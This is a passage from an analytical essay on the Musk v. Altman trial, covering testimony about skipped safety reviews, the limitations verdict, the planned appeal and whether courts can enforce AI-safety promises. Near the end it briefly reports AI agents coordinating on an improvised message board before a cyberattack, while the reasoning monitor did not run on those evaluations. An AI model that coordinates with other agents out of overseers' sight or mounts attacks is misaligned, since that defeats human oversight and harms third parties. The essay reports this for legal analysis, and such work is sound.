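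The outcome of the dismissal supports both sides. The directors were able to remove the chief executive, as a nonprofit board should be. But they gave way when employees sided with Altman and Microsoft worked to bring him back. TechCrunch reported that an offer to buy employees' shares was under way at the time. Staff who stood to make money from the sale had a reason to want stability, so their support for Altman is weak evidence that the board had misjudged him.

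Toner testified that building AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that the methods of OpenAI's internal safety board had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time (Lopatto, 2026). Her testimony suggests that early reviews were poor but improving, which makes it harder to say how much protection anyone lost when OpenAI skipped a review.

OpenAI's answer came mainly from Altman, who took the stand on 12 May. Molo began his cross-examination by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman replied. He admitted that there had probably been times when he did not tell the truth and that he had heard people call him a liar, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). He rejected the other witnesses' description of him as dishonest, telling the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson"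 (Fortune, 2026), but this general denial does little to answer specific accusations.

McCauley saw OpenAI's failures as a reason for stronger government regulation. If one chief executive makes all the decisions while the public good is at stake, she said, "that's very suboptimal".

### Mira Murati and the missed safety review

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, made the most specific accusation about safety. In a deposition played on 6 May, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed models before release. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

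Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's general counsel, and found that what he and Altman were saying "were not the same thing" (quoted in Shopifreaks, *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath that CEO Sam Altman*, 2026). The model was probably GPT-4 Turbo, because Molo later described a very similar incident involving that model to another witness.

Murati's account is better evidence than a general complaint about Altman's character, because it concerns a particular statement that she checked against what Kwon, the company's top lawyer, said. It still leaves open whether Altman lied or had misunderstood the legal advice, which depends on what Kwon had told him. Murati now runs Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, so she has a commercial interest in OpenAI's reputation, though she testified under oath.

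Even if Altman did lie, that would not be enough to prove Musk's claims. It would show that the chief executive was willing to avoid an internal safety check, but not that OpenAI had taken money given for one purpose and used it for another.

### Rosie Campbell

Rosie Campbell, one of the twelve former employees whose brief the judge had refused a year earlier, testified in person on 7 May. She had joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked on its AGI readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. She left in 2024 after OpenAI disbanded the team. OpenAI also closed its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping highly capable AI under human control.

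Campbell said that people at OpenAI often talked about AGI and safety when she arrived, but that the company gradually became "more like a product-focused organization". She also worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return had less experience with safety than those they replaced. OpenAI had offered members of the disbanded teams a chance to find other jobs there, but she saw none in which she could continue her work.

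She also said Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the deployment safety board had evaluated it. She did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she thought OpenAI needed to get used to following its procedures before the technology became more powerful. This is a sensible argument about precedent, but it did not include an example of harm.

OpenAI's lawyers used cross-examination to link money with the mission, and reports differ on how much Campbell conceded. TechCrunch reported that she accepted that building AGI would probably require significant funding, while The Mendocino Voice reported that she said computing power was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". She may have been answering two different questions, because an organisation can help make AI safe without building AGI itself.

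The lawyers also got her to say that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. This testimony was effective for OpenAI, but she had not worked for xAI, and the comparison did not contradict anything she had said about OpenAI.

Outside court, OpenAI publishes evaluations of its models and a safety framework. In February 2026 it hired a new head of preparedness from Anthropic. It later declined to comment to TechCrunch on its current approach to AGI alignment.

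### Safety and the duties of a nonprofit board

Musk's lawyers tried to connect these incidents to the law through David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and an expert on how nonprofits operate. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said that a board could not accept that conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe.

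"What matters is the process issue," he said. OpenAI had said that safety was a key part of its mission and would come before profit, so he thought its board had to make sure that required reviews took place. This reasoning didn't depend on how dangerous the model was, so jurors could conclude that a nonprofit had neglected its mission without understanding how to test a language model.

But Schizer gave his opinion on facts that Molo still had to prove. He also described good practice for nonprofit boards, while Musk had to prove a breach of the terms of his own gifts, and a board can fall well short of good practice without breaking a promise to a particular donor.

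On cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyer Randall Jackson objected that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology. Schizer replied that he didn't need to in order to judge a nonprofit board's responsibilities. Jackson pointed out that the nonprofit's stake in the business was worth an estimated $200 billion, and asked whether there was any part of its mission it could not afford to pursue. Schizer answered that it could have had more. Jackson's question was a strong reply to the complaint that the charity had lost out financially, but it did not address the missed reviews, since a rich nonprofit can also fail to supervise its business.

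### Musk's record at xAI

The judge refused most of Musk's request to exclude evidence about xAI's business practices, its chatbot Grok and his 2025 bid for OpenAI's assets. She called his involvement in xAI "highly relevant" because his credibility and possible financial incentives were at issue.

William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, used the evidence to question whether Musk believed in the principles he was suing over. Musk agreed on the stand that Tesla, SpaceX, Neuralink and xAI were all for-profit businesses, and that xAI had not open-sourced its latest models. Savitt asked why Musk had never founded a nonprofit to develop AGI if nonprofit status mattered so much. "I did. I created OpenAI," Musk answered. "Why would I create another one?"

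Musk did worse on safety itself. He admitted he did not know what "safety cards" were, although xAI issues them for its own models, according to *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*. Savitt also confronted him with his remark calling OpenAI's safety team "jackasses". Near the end of the trial, an OpenAI employee testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" for questioning Musk's plan for AGI, KTVU reported. OpenAI's lawyers did not bring up the harms linked to Grok in the week Musk testified, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

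OpenAI also presented evidence that Musk had wanted control. Brockman testified that in an early discussion about who should be chief executive, Musk "said people needed to know he was in charge". According to OpenAI, Musk had been content with a for-profit company as long as he would run it, and objected only after others had built a successful one.

This evidence was relevant because Musk had no gift agreement and was asking jurors to trust his memory of his intentions. Someone who runs a closed, for-profit AI company is a less convincing witness when he says that openness and nonprofit status were essential to him. But xAI's conduct after 2023 is weak evidence of what Musk meant when he donated years earlier. It also could not excuse OpenAI if its leaders had misused charitable assets, because a bad motive for suing does not make a claim false.

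Two days before the trial, Musk and Brockman exchanged texts about a possible settlement. After the talks failed, Musk wrote that by the end of the week Brockman and Altman would be "the most hated men in America". The texts might have revealed more about Musk's motive, but the judge ruled them inadmissible. A court filing made them public.

### What became public

The US District Court for the Northern District of California broadcast live audio of the trial from 4 May, as it announced in *Musk v. Altman trial* (2026), so anyone could listen to most of the safety testimony. Exhibits came out gradually, and The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) collected emails and corporate documents going back to 2015.

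The public benefited mainly from the sworn accounts of people who had run or supervised OpenAI. In 2023 the board had explained Altman's dismissal only in general terms. The trial added the directors' detailed reasons, along with testimony from Murati about the disputed legal clearance and from Campbell about the release in India. It also added new testimony about the models that the Safety and Security Committee had delayed. OpenAI had no general duty to publish any of this, and the former employees could not have forced it to.

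The verdict rested on timing, so the jurors did not decide whether Altman lied to Murati, whether OpenAI skipped required reviews, or whether the directors were right to dismiss him. The judge adopted the verdict without making findings on those questions.

The testimony is also a poor guide to OpenAI's overall safety record. Musk's lawyers chose incidents that would damage Altman or show a weak board, mostly from 2023 and 2024. Bloomberg reported that Molo focused his closing argument on Musk's donations, Microsoft's $13 billion investment and the defendants' personal enrichment. He had little reason to present a complete picture of how OpenAI tested its models.

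A regulator could start from the testimony but would probably have to question the witnesses again before relying on it. California's November 2026 suit is much closer to the trial that Judge Gonzalez Rogers said might happen one day, because evidence about how OpenAI tests and monitors its models would bear directly on the state's claims.

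## The time limit that decided the case

The jurors first had to decide whether Musk had sued in time, and their answer ended the case. Most legal claims have a deadline because witnesses forget, documents go missing, and people need to rely on arrangements that nobody has challenged. By the time Musk sued in 2024, OpenAI had run its business through a for-profit subsidiary for five years. The law gave him two or three years, depending on the claim, from when he knew or should have known about the alleged wrong. The two sides disagreed about when that was.

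### How the deadline works

A statute of limitations sets how long a plaintiff has to sue, counting from when the claim "accrues". FindLaw's text of the January 2026 order gives the general rule that a claim accrues once its last element is in place. For breach of a charitable trust, that element is normally the breach itself, so a donor who only expects a breach has no claim yet and the period hasn't started.

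California courts also apply a discovery rule, which delays accrual until the plaintiff "discovers, or has reason to discover" the claim. Without it, a defendant could avoid liability by hiding a breach until the deadline passed. The clock can start before the plaintiff has proof, and ignoring warning signs doesn't delay the deadline. Someone who has seen enough to start asking questions is on what lawyers call "inquiry notice".

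Tolling instead pauses a time limit that has already started running. A court might pause the time limit while a defendant conceals what it did, or the two sides might agree in writing to pause it while they negotiate. Musk relied mainly on the discovery rule, saying he did not understand what OpenAI had done until Microsoft's $10 billion investment.

The judge's instructions gave a time limit for each of the three claims at trial, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman week 3 analysis* (2026). Counting back that length of time from the day Musk sued gives each claim's cut-off date. If he knew or should have known before that date that he could bring the claim, he was too late. The table also includes the fraud claim, which he dropped before trial.

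| Claim | Period | Date Musk sued | Cut-off date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Three years | 5 August 2024 | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | Two years | 5 August 2024 | 5 August 2022 |
| Microsoft's alleged aiding and abetting | Three years | 14 November 2024 | 14 November 2021 |
| Fraud | Three years | 5 August 2024 | 5 August 2021 |

The unjust enrichment claim had the shorter time limit because Musk's lawyers conceded that it rested on an implied agreement rather than fraud. California allows two years to sue over an unwritten obligation. The concession gave Musk one year less to sue, but it probably didn't change the result, since the jury also found his trust claim late under the three-year limit.

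The judge counted the time limit back from Musk's federal lawsuit, not from the state suit he had filed in February 2024 and then withdrawn. Counting from the state suit would have moved the cut-off for the trust claim back to the end of February 2021, just before Microsoft's second investment. The earlier cut-off would have helped Musk only if nothing before it had put him on notice.

### What Musk knew and when

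The evidence in the January 2026 order and at trial covered more than five years. Most of the events below happened before the earliest cut-off date.

| Date | Event | The defendants' reading | Musk's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Musk began to suspect he was "being swindled" and stopped his quarterly payments | He had discovered the alleged fraud | Altman and Brockman then reassured him, and he kept paying the rent |
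| February 2018 | He suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla | He had proposed a for-profit structure himself | He had insisted that OpenAI remain philanthropic |
| August 2018 | Altman sent him a term sheet for OpenAI LP, and he did not reply | He had the plan in writing | OpenAI was not open about how far the change would go |
| March 2019 | Altman sent him a draft announcement of OpenAI LP | He knew about the for-profit subsidiary | Altman left out the size of the profit cap and the transfer of assets |
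| July 2019 | Microsoft announced its $1 billion investment | The commercial turn was public | This deal was not a problem |
| September 2020 | He wrote that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft" | He knew enough to sue | He did not yet think Microsoft's deals gave him a claim |
| March 2021 | Microsoft invested another $2 billion | This was another deal before every cut-off date | This deal was not a problem either |
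| January 2023 | Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion | The clock had started years earlier | This was the breach, or at least the moment he recognised it |

The events of 2017 matter less to the trust claim than to the fraud claims. A false promise can be fraud from the day someone relies on it, so Musk's suspicions in 2017 could have started the time limit on the fraud claims. But OpenAI had no for-profit subsidiary until 2019, so in 2017 it could hardly have broken a promise to remain a nonprofit. Dropping the fraud claims therefore made Musk's awkward testimony about being "swindled" less important to the deadline.

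The March 2019 exchange was more damaging because it showed that Musk knew the subsidiary existed. He did not answer Altman's draft announcement, but when the news came out five days later, he asked Altman to be explicit that Musk had "no financial interest" in the subsidiary.

Musk could reasonably argue that he did not know the most important facts about OpenAI's for-profit arm. Altman had told him that investors understood "they should never expect a profit", although the cap on their returns was above $250 billion. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told him the details of the cap or about the transfer of "substantially all" of the nonprofit's assets. Musk's lawyers called the company's public disclosures "bare bones" and said OpenAI had changed so gradually that no single step revealed the full change.

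But the discovery rule also covers what Musk should have found out. OpenAI publicly announced that employees and investors would receive a "capped return", which should have made a careful donor suspect that someone expected a profit. Altman had also sent Musk the term sheet about six months earlier. Musk could have asked him how high the cap was and where the staff and technology had gone. OpenAI might not have answered fully, but a refusal would also have been a warning.

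Musk's public remarks in September 2020 that Microsoft had "captured" OpenAI were probably the best evidence against him. Microsoft's lawyer Russell Cohen returned to the word repeatedly at trial, Piedmont Exedra reported. The remarks are hard to reconcile with Musk's testimony that Microsoft's first two deals were not a problem. If he believed Microsoft had captured a charity he had funded, he had good reason to look into it.

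If the time limit on the trust claim started with that remark, Musk had until September 2023 to sue. Even on this reading, he would have had eight months to act after the $10 billion deal in 2023 that, by his own account, revealed the breach. He first sued in February 2024, and the lawsuit that counted came almost a year after the deadline.

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told jurors that the deal was a "horse of a different color". It was five times the size of the previous investment and gave Microsoft broader rights to OpenAI's intellectual property. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) says the deal removed the profit caps, but the January order shows that it set a new ceiling, which would rise by 20 per cent a year. At that rate, the ceiling would double in about four years, so Musk could fairly say that it would limit profits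 less and less over time.

Reports differ on whether Musk dated his discovery to late 2022 or to January 2023, when the companies agreed the deal. Both dates fall after all the cut-offs. His lawyers also cited Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023, and Microsoft's part in his return, as signs that OpenAI's leaders no longer served the charity.

Musk made two arguments about the 2023 deal. The first was that the breach had happened earlier but he had no reason to know about it, which depends on the discovery rule. The second was that the breach was not complete until 2023, so his earlier suspicions would matter much less. The second argument fits poorly with his evidence of a breach, because OpenAI moved nearly all of the nonprofit's technology and staff into the subsidiary after creating it in 2019. Relying on those older events strengthened his accusation but also lengthened the time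 between the alleged breach and his lawsuit.

The defendants' position was also awkward, because they had to argue that Musk knew about his claims by 2020 while denying that he had ever had any. The law allows a defendant to argue both that there was no breach and that, if there was one, the plaintiff found out about it too long ago to sue.

They also argued that Musk's donations were spent years before the cut-off dates, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). If a trust covered only his money, and that money had been spent on salaries and rent by 2020, nobody could have misused it in 2023. Musk could answer that the money had paid for technology, and that the trust followed the technology into the for-profit business, but he would then have to connect his gifts to what OpenAI owned in 2023.

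### The same defence at three stages

OpenAI raised the time limit three times before two different kinds of decision-maker, and it succeeded only when jurors could weigh the evidence.

OpenAI argued in its motion to dismiss that the time limit on the fraud claim had started running in 2019, when Altman emailed Musk about the first for-profit entity. In May 2025 Gonzalez Rogers replied that the email "did not relate to OpenAI, Inc.", the nonprofit at the centre of the alleged promises, and held that she could not decide the issue "on this record". The distinction is fine, since the nonprofit had created and controlled the new company. But she was assessing only the complaint, and its allegations did not establish that Musk knew what was happening to the nonprofit.

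OpenAI raised the time limit again at summary judgment, this time with the emails and Musk's pre-trial testimony as evidence. It argued that he had discovered the alleged fraud in 2017 or, alternatively, in 2019. The judge cited an earlier decision that a party seeking a ruling on notice without a trial has "an extremely difficult burden". In January 2026 she found "competing narratives" about what Musk knew and left the jury to decide whether he had filed the fraud and unjust enrichment claims in time.

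She did not rule on the deadline for the trust claim in that order. In its motion, OpenAI argued instead that Musk had no standing and had not created a trust. The first full test of the claim's time limit therefore came at trial.

At summary judgment, the judge had to accept Musk's version of events wherever the evidence reasonably allowed it. The jurors, who had watched lawyers question him about those events under oath, were free to disbelieve him. Their quick verdict therefore doesn't mean that she was wrong to let the case go to trial.

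### The verdict

The judge gave the jury seventeen pages of instructions on Thursday 14 May, and deliberations began the following Monday at 8:30 am. At 10:23 am, a court official handed her a note that the jurors had finished, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2026). She was already hearing an expert testify about possible remedies, which she planned to decide without the jury.

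The nine jurors were unanimous. Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* describes the form they completed. They answered "yes" to Question 1, whether the statute of limitations barred the trust claim, and to Question 3, whether it barred the unjust enrichment claim. The form's instructions were then to skip everything else.

The verdict was advisory, but the judge had said beforehand that she would accept it. She dismissed the claims orally and said a brief written ruling would follow. "I think there is a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding," she said, which was why she was ready to dismiss the case "on the spot". Gold and Delouya report in *Musk loses case against OpenAI* that the court accepted the jury's findings "as its own".

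The jury decided only that Musk had brought his two claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman too late. It did not decide:

- whether his donations created a charitable trust
- whether anyone broke its terms
- whether the defendants had enriched themselves unjustly
- whether Microsoft had knowingly helped
- whether either of OpenAI's two other defences applied.

One of those defences was laches, which can defeat a claim if the plaintiff's unreasonable delay harmed the defendant. It resembles a statute of limitations but has no fixed period. The other was "unclean hands", under which a court can refuse to help a plaintiff who has behaved badly in the same matter. OpenAI based this defence on Musk's efforts to hire away its staff for a rival business.

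Some reports credited the jury with findings it did not make. MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026) said the form recorded that the defendants "did not breach" the trust, a question the jurors never considered. The Daily Journal reported that the jury had also found the claim against Microsoft too late, but the jurors skipped the questions about Microsoft, and the judge dismissed that claim herself. Skipping them was probably sensible, because Microsoft's cut-off date was only three months later than the one for the trust claim. If Musk knew about the alleged breach early enough to miss the earlier date, he would struggle to meet the later one.

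The jurors also did not say when the time limit had started to run. They might have chosen the March 2019 announcement, Musk's September 2020 remarks or some other event. The instructions also covered what Musk should have known, so the jurors did not have to find that he actually knew about a breach.

Both sides exaggerated what the jury had decided. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, called the verdict "a substantive one" and said that Musk had been "sitting on" his claims to use them against a competitor. The jurors did not have to decide why he waited. The Decoder reported that Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and wrote that the only question was "WHEN they did it!", but finding that his claims came too late did not establish that they were true.

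Calling the deadline a technicality also understates its importance. OpenAI had spent years hiring staff, signing contracts and raising money under the structure Musk was attacking. He was asking a court to undo much of that, and an earlier lawsuit would have been far less disruptive.

### The appeal

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit because the ruling would set "a precedent to loot charities". That overstates the ruling's reach, since a trial court's decision doesn't bind other judges, and the ruling did not approve anything OpenAI had done. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that he also accused the judge of using the jury "as a fig leaf". That accusation is hard to reconcile with her refusal in January to end most of the case on the time limit.

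Reports from May describe an appeal that Musk planned but had not yet filed. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* said his lawyers had not yet set out their arguments but would probably challenge both the finding on timing and the dismissal. The Ninth Circuit appears not to have ruled as of early December 2026.

The appeal may also have to wait because the verdict did not resolve Musk's antitrust claims or OpenAI's counterclaims, which were in the second phase of the case. Federal appeals courts normally hear a case only after the trial court has dealt with every claim, unless the judge enters a separate final judgment on some of them.

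If the appeal goes ahead, Musk's chances will depend on what kind of mistake he alleges.

| Alleged mistake | How the Ninth Circuit reviews it | Musk's likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The judge misstated the law on accrual or discovery | It decides the legal question afresh | He has to find an error in the instructions that affected the result |
| An instruction was accurate but misleading | It asks whether she abused her discretion | Judges have some freedom in how they explain the law |
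| The finding that he sued too late was wrong | It overturns a judge's finding only if it is clearly wrong | His own emails and public remarks support the finding |

In another case about Musk, the Ninth Circuit (2024) set out the two standards for jury instructions. The disputed instructions concerned what he had known. The court said an error requires reversal unless it was "more probably than not harmless", and it upheld the result.

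The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* predicts that the appeal will depend on a narrow legal question, perhaps when a reasonable plaintiff should have understood that OpenAI had changed. Musk would do best to frame the appeal around such a question. For example, he could argue that the instructions gave jurors too little latitude to treat the 2023 deal as a separate breach with its own deadline. He will probably lose if he argues only that the jury should have believed him.

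Musk has another possible argument because the jury was only advisory. A federal judge who uses an advisory jury must still make her own findings of fact and explain her legal conclusions. If her written ruling merely repeated the jury's two answers, Musk could ask the Ninth Circuit to send the case back for a fuller explanation. That might gain him time, but the same judge could then explain why she agreed with the jury.

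If Musk won completely on the time limit, the case would return to the trial court, where he would still have to prove that his gifts created a trust and that OpenAI broke it.

### A safety promise abandoned in small steps

Musk's argument that OpenAI changed "by a matter of degrees" would apply even better to many safety commitments, because a laboratory is more likely to weaken its testing gradually than to announce that it is abandoning safety.

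Suppose a donor gives a laboratory $10 million in 2027 under a written agreement that it will test every new model for dangerous abilities before release. In 2028 the laboratory cuts the tests from eight weeks to four. In 2029 it announces that minor updates no longer need testing. In 2033 it releases a major new model without any tests, and the donor sues.

A lawsuit in 2028 would probably have been premature. The laboratory was still testing every model, and the agreement did not say how long the testing had to continue. The donor might have been right to worry, but the last element of the claim, a breach, was missing.

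The 2029 announcement is harder to judge. If a minor update counts as a "new model", the laboratory broke the agreement as soon as it released one untested, and the donor had three years to sue. A lawyer might have advised against suing, because the update was probably harmless and a court might have thought the donor petty. But by 2033 the deadline for that breach would have passed.

Whether the donor could still sue over the 2033 release depends on how the court views the earlier change. The laboratory would argue that it abandoned the promise in 2029 and that everything afterwards followed from that. The donor would answer that each untested release was a new breach. California law gives the donor some support. *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions* (2013), the decision that the judge quoted on accrual, was about repeated overcharging for copiers. The California Supreme Court held that each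 wrongful bill could start its own limitations period, so a customer who was too late to sue over the old bills could still sue over the recent ones.

A promise to test every model resembles a monthly bill because the duty recurs with each release. Musk's alleged condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit is less like that because it describes what kind of organisation OpenAI should be. A court can therefore more easily say that OpenAI broke it once, in 2019, and that the later deals followed from that breach. Specific, recurring duties would thus protect donors who care about safety better than a general promise about the laboratory's character.

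Musk could probably have sued in 2019 or 2020 without being premature in this sense. By his own account of the trust, the transfer of nearly all the nonprofit's technology and staff was already a breach. But his case would have been weak. OpenAI would have replied that the nonprofit still controlled the business and that investors' returns were capped. Even in 2025, when Musk had much more evidence of commercialisation, the judge called his claim a "toss-up". Brockman's private notes came out only because the lawsuit forced him to hand them over.

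The time limit can start when a donor has reason to suspect a breach, but the best evidence is often inside the organisation, and the donor can't demand it without suing. A donor who waits for better evidence risks missing the deadline, while one who sues on suspicion may pay for a case that a judge throws out and lose any remaining influence with the organisation.

A donor can reduce the risk without suing at the first sign of trouble. After each change, the donor could write to the laboratory and ask it to sign a tolling agreement while the two sides talk, though it could refuse. Better still, the original gift agreement could require the laboratory to confirm in writing each year that it has tested every model. A missing statement would warn the donor early, and a false one would help show that the laboratory had concealed the breach.

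California's attorney general has more time, because Government Code section 12596 allows ten years after a claim accrues to enforce a charitable trust. If that period began in March 2019, the state could challenge the creation of OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary until March 2029, although it has agreed not to object to the recapitalisation that replaced the subsidiary.

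## Whether a court can enforce a safety promise

A plaintiff who has standing, sues in time, and proves that OpenAI owed a duty and broke it has cleared every obstacle that could have stopped Musk, but the judge still has to decide what to order. Courts most often order a defendant to pay money, which wouldn't require OpenAI to test a model or delay its release. For that, the plaintiff needs an injunction requiring OpenAI to take a particular precaution, and Musk never asked for one.

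### How Musk's expert reached $134 billion

Musk's largest request was for disgorgement, which makes a defendant give up what it gained from a wrong, even if that far exceeds the plaintiff's loss. Musk had donated about $38 million, and in January 2026 his lawyers asked for between $79 billion and $134 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026).

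C. Paul Wazzan, a financial economist, produced the figures. According to Darrow's *Looking Past Valuation Headlines*, he started with the value of OpenAI's for-profit business, then about $500 billion, took the nonprofit's share, and credited Musk with 50 to 75 per cent of it. The nonprofit's 26 per cent stake was worth $130 billion. Half of that is $65 billion, close to the $65.5 billion at the bottom of his range for OpenAI. The top of the range, $109.4 billion, implies a stake of about $146 billion at 75 per cent, so he probably valued the stake in more than one way. He used a similar method to reach $13.3 billion to $25.1 billion for Microsoft.

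The result depends heavily on Musk's percentage. Wazzan based it on four factors, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California listed in its pretrial order:

- Musk's share of the money OpenAI received before he left in 2018
- the stake proposed for him in a 2017 draft list of shareholders
- his current stake in xAI
- his contributions other than money.

The first factor is clearly relevant. The second is weaker, because the founders never agreed on the company described in that draft. The third is weaker still, since Musk's share of a company he started in 2023 doesn't measure what he did for a different one years earlier. According to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk accused of making up math to squeeze $134B from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI argued that the calculation reduced the contributions of ChatGPT's inventors to "zero". But the judge found that Wazzan had compared Musk's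 contributions with other people's.

She was still unimpressed at the March 2026 hearing. The Information reported that she said Wazzan was "pulling these numbers out of the air" and that, when Musk's lawyer mentioned the range of 50 to 75 per cent, she added "or 2%". Two per cent of a $130 billion stake would be $2.6 billion.

The judge let the expert testify anyway, because she had to decide only whether his method was reliable enough for a jury to hear, not whether his estimate was correct. Startups are hard to value, Musk's claims were unusual, and OpenAI could challenge the weak points in cross-examination.

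Microsoft objected that Wazzan had not separated its wrongdoing from OpenAI's. The judge replied that he did not have to, because someone who helps with a wrong can be liable for the wrong itself. The defendants also objected that Wazzan had double counted by assuming that Microsoft's stake should return to the nonprofit. The judge left that issue for after the trial and noted that Musk could not recover the same money twice.

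Musk's late request to send the money to the nonprofit created another problem. If Darrow's account of the method is right, Wazzan measured OpenAI's gains as a share of the nonprofit's own stake, so an order to pay that sum to the nonprofit might have given it something it already owned. The judge could have made the nonprofit richer only by taking the money from another party, such as Microsoft, OpenAI Group PBC, or Altman and Brockman personally. Days before the verdict, Local News Matters wrote that nobody had yet explained how the payment would work.

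### What Musk's remedies would have done for safety

Repayment would probably have changed safety practice least. According to Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), the nonprofit's stake is now worth close to $200 billion, and in March 2026 the nonprofit planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. It can already afford to hire people to supervise the company. A huge payment might have slowed OpenAI by leaving it less to spend on computing power, but a company short of money may also spend less on testing.

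Removing Altman could have had a more direct effect, since the chief executive influences which models the company releases and when. Mira Murati's testimony about the disputed safety review, if true, is a reason to want someone else in the job. But the same board would have chosen his successor, who would have faced the same investors and competitors.

Reversing the restructuring might have changed the most, depending on how much of it the judge undid. Mekelburg and Burnson reported that Musk wanted OpenAI restored as a nonprofit research organisation. If that meant undoing the 2019 transfer, the staff and technology would have returned to the charity, which could not sell shares to pay for computing power. OpenAI would probably have built large models more slowly, and its directors would have had no shareholders to satisfy.

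If the judge had undone only the October 2025 recapitalisation, the business would have become a limited liability company again. Its operating agreement put the charitable mission before everything else, as Not For Private Gain pointed out in a letter opposing the change. The current rule puts the mission first only on safety and security issues. Going back would therefore have strengthened the duty to the mission on paper, but the judge would also have had to decide what happened to the safety terms the states had secured in exchange for the recapitalisation.

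The old structure, in which a charity controlled the business and the mission came first, may offer less protection than people expect. By Murati's and Rosie Campbell's accounts, OpenAI tried to avoid one review and missed another while that structure was in place. None of Musk's remedies would have required the company to carry out its reviews.

The jury ended the case before the judge decided how far Musk could pursue the removals and the reversal. In April, OpenAI had complained to her that his proposals were a "legal ambush" just before trial.

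### Why a safety order is hard to get

An injunction has to describe the required conduct clearly, because a company that disobeys can be in contempt of court. Many safety promises are too vague for this. If a judge ordered OpenAI to "be safe", the company would have no way of knowing whether it had complied. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, is more detailed than the Charter. But it contained no safeguards for models with a "critical" level of capability, and a court can't easily enforce safeguards that haven't been written. OpenAI intended to update the framework before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain found that by September 2026, OpenAI had classed its Astra model as critical for cyberattacks without having made the update.

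But courts can enforce fairly broad purposes. The osteopathic college's trustees could argue that a conventional medical school was something different without a document listing every course. A judge can also identify the definite part of a vague promise. If OpenAI has promised adequate testing and runs no tests, a judge need not define "adequate" to find that it broke the promise. The October 2025 terms also have a definite part. Not For Private Gain noted in its November 2025 review that, under California's memorandum, safety and security issues include everything that members of the Safety and Security Committee decide in that role. OpenAI would find it hard to argue that a matter before the committee was purely commercial.

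Courts' deference to directors is another obstacle. Judges generally assume that directors know their business better than a court does, and won't overrule an honest decision just because it turned out badly. Delaware applies a similar rule to public benefit corporations. Under section 365 of its corporate law (Delaware Code, *Public Benefit Corporations*), directors who balance competing interests satisfy their duties if they are informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" the decision. Directors who read a worrying test report, discuss it and release the model anyway would probably meet that standard.

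Directors would have less legal protection if they had never seen the report, because their decision would not have been informed. They also lose much of that protection if they stand to gain personally. Courts are used to examining self-dealing, and they don't need to understand AI to determine whether a director had invested in a supplier. This is less helpful for safety, because a director who rushes a release usually hopes that the whole company will profit, and under section 365 owning the company's shares does not by itself create a conflict of interest.

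The mission-only rule could narrow the deference further. A judge would only have to decide whether the directors had considered investors' profits when they settled on four weeks of testing, not whether four weeks was enough. Written evidence of that kind of motive is rare, but Brockman's notes show that it sometimes exists.

Proving a breach before anyone gets hurt is difficult because the evidence is usually inside the company. OpenAI's agents began exchanging messages on an improvised board on 12 May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Someone who sued in June to stop the tests would have been right, but outsiders didn't know about the messages. Even with the evidence, a plaintiff might have struggled to persuade a judge that a message board would lead to a cyberattack.

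A plaintiff can avoid some of this difficulty by suing over a missed step instead of a predicted disaster. Skipping a required review is a breach even if the model turns out to be harmless, as David Schizer argued at Musk's trial. An attorney general can also demand evidence before suing. California served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September 2026 (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), seven weeks before it filed its complaint but only after the attack.

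The last problem is that a judge would have to supervise the order. A judge can block a merger with one order, but an order about safety testing could last for years while the models and tests keep changing. Each side would bring experts, and the judge would have to decide whether a new test was as good as the old one. Companies also look for ways around orders. Judge Gonzalez Rogers has experience of this, because in 2025 she found that Apple had wilfully disobeyed her 2021 order about App Store payments.

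That case also shows that a judge can supervise a powerful technology company, though slowly. Supervision is easier when the order is narrow. OpenAI has acknowledged that the software that checks its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble "did not run on the evaluations" that led to the attack. A court could order OpenAI to run that software on every such test and keep the logs, and an outside monitor could check them. The court could also forbid OpenAI to release a model without the Safety and Security Committee's approval, leaving the technical judgement to the committee.

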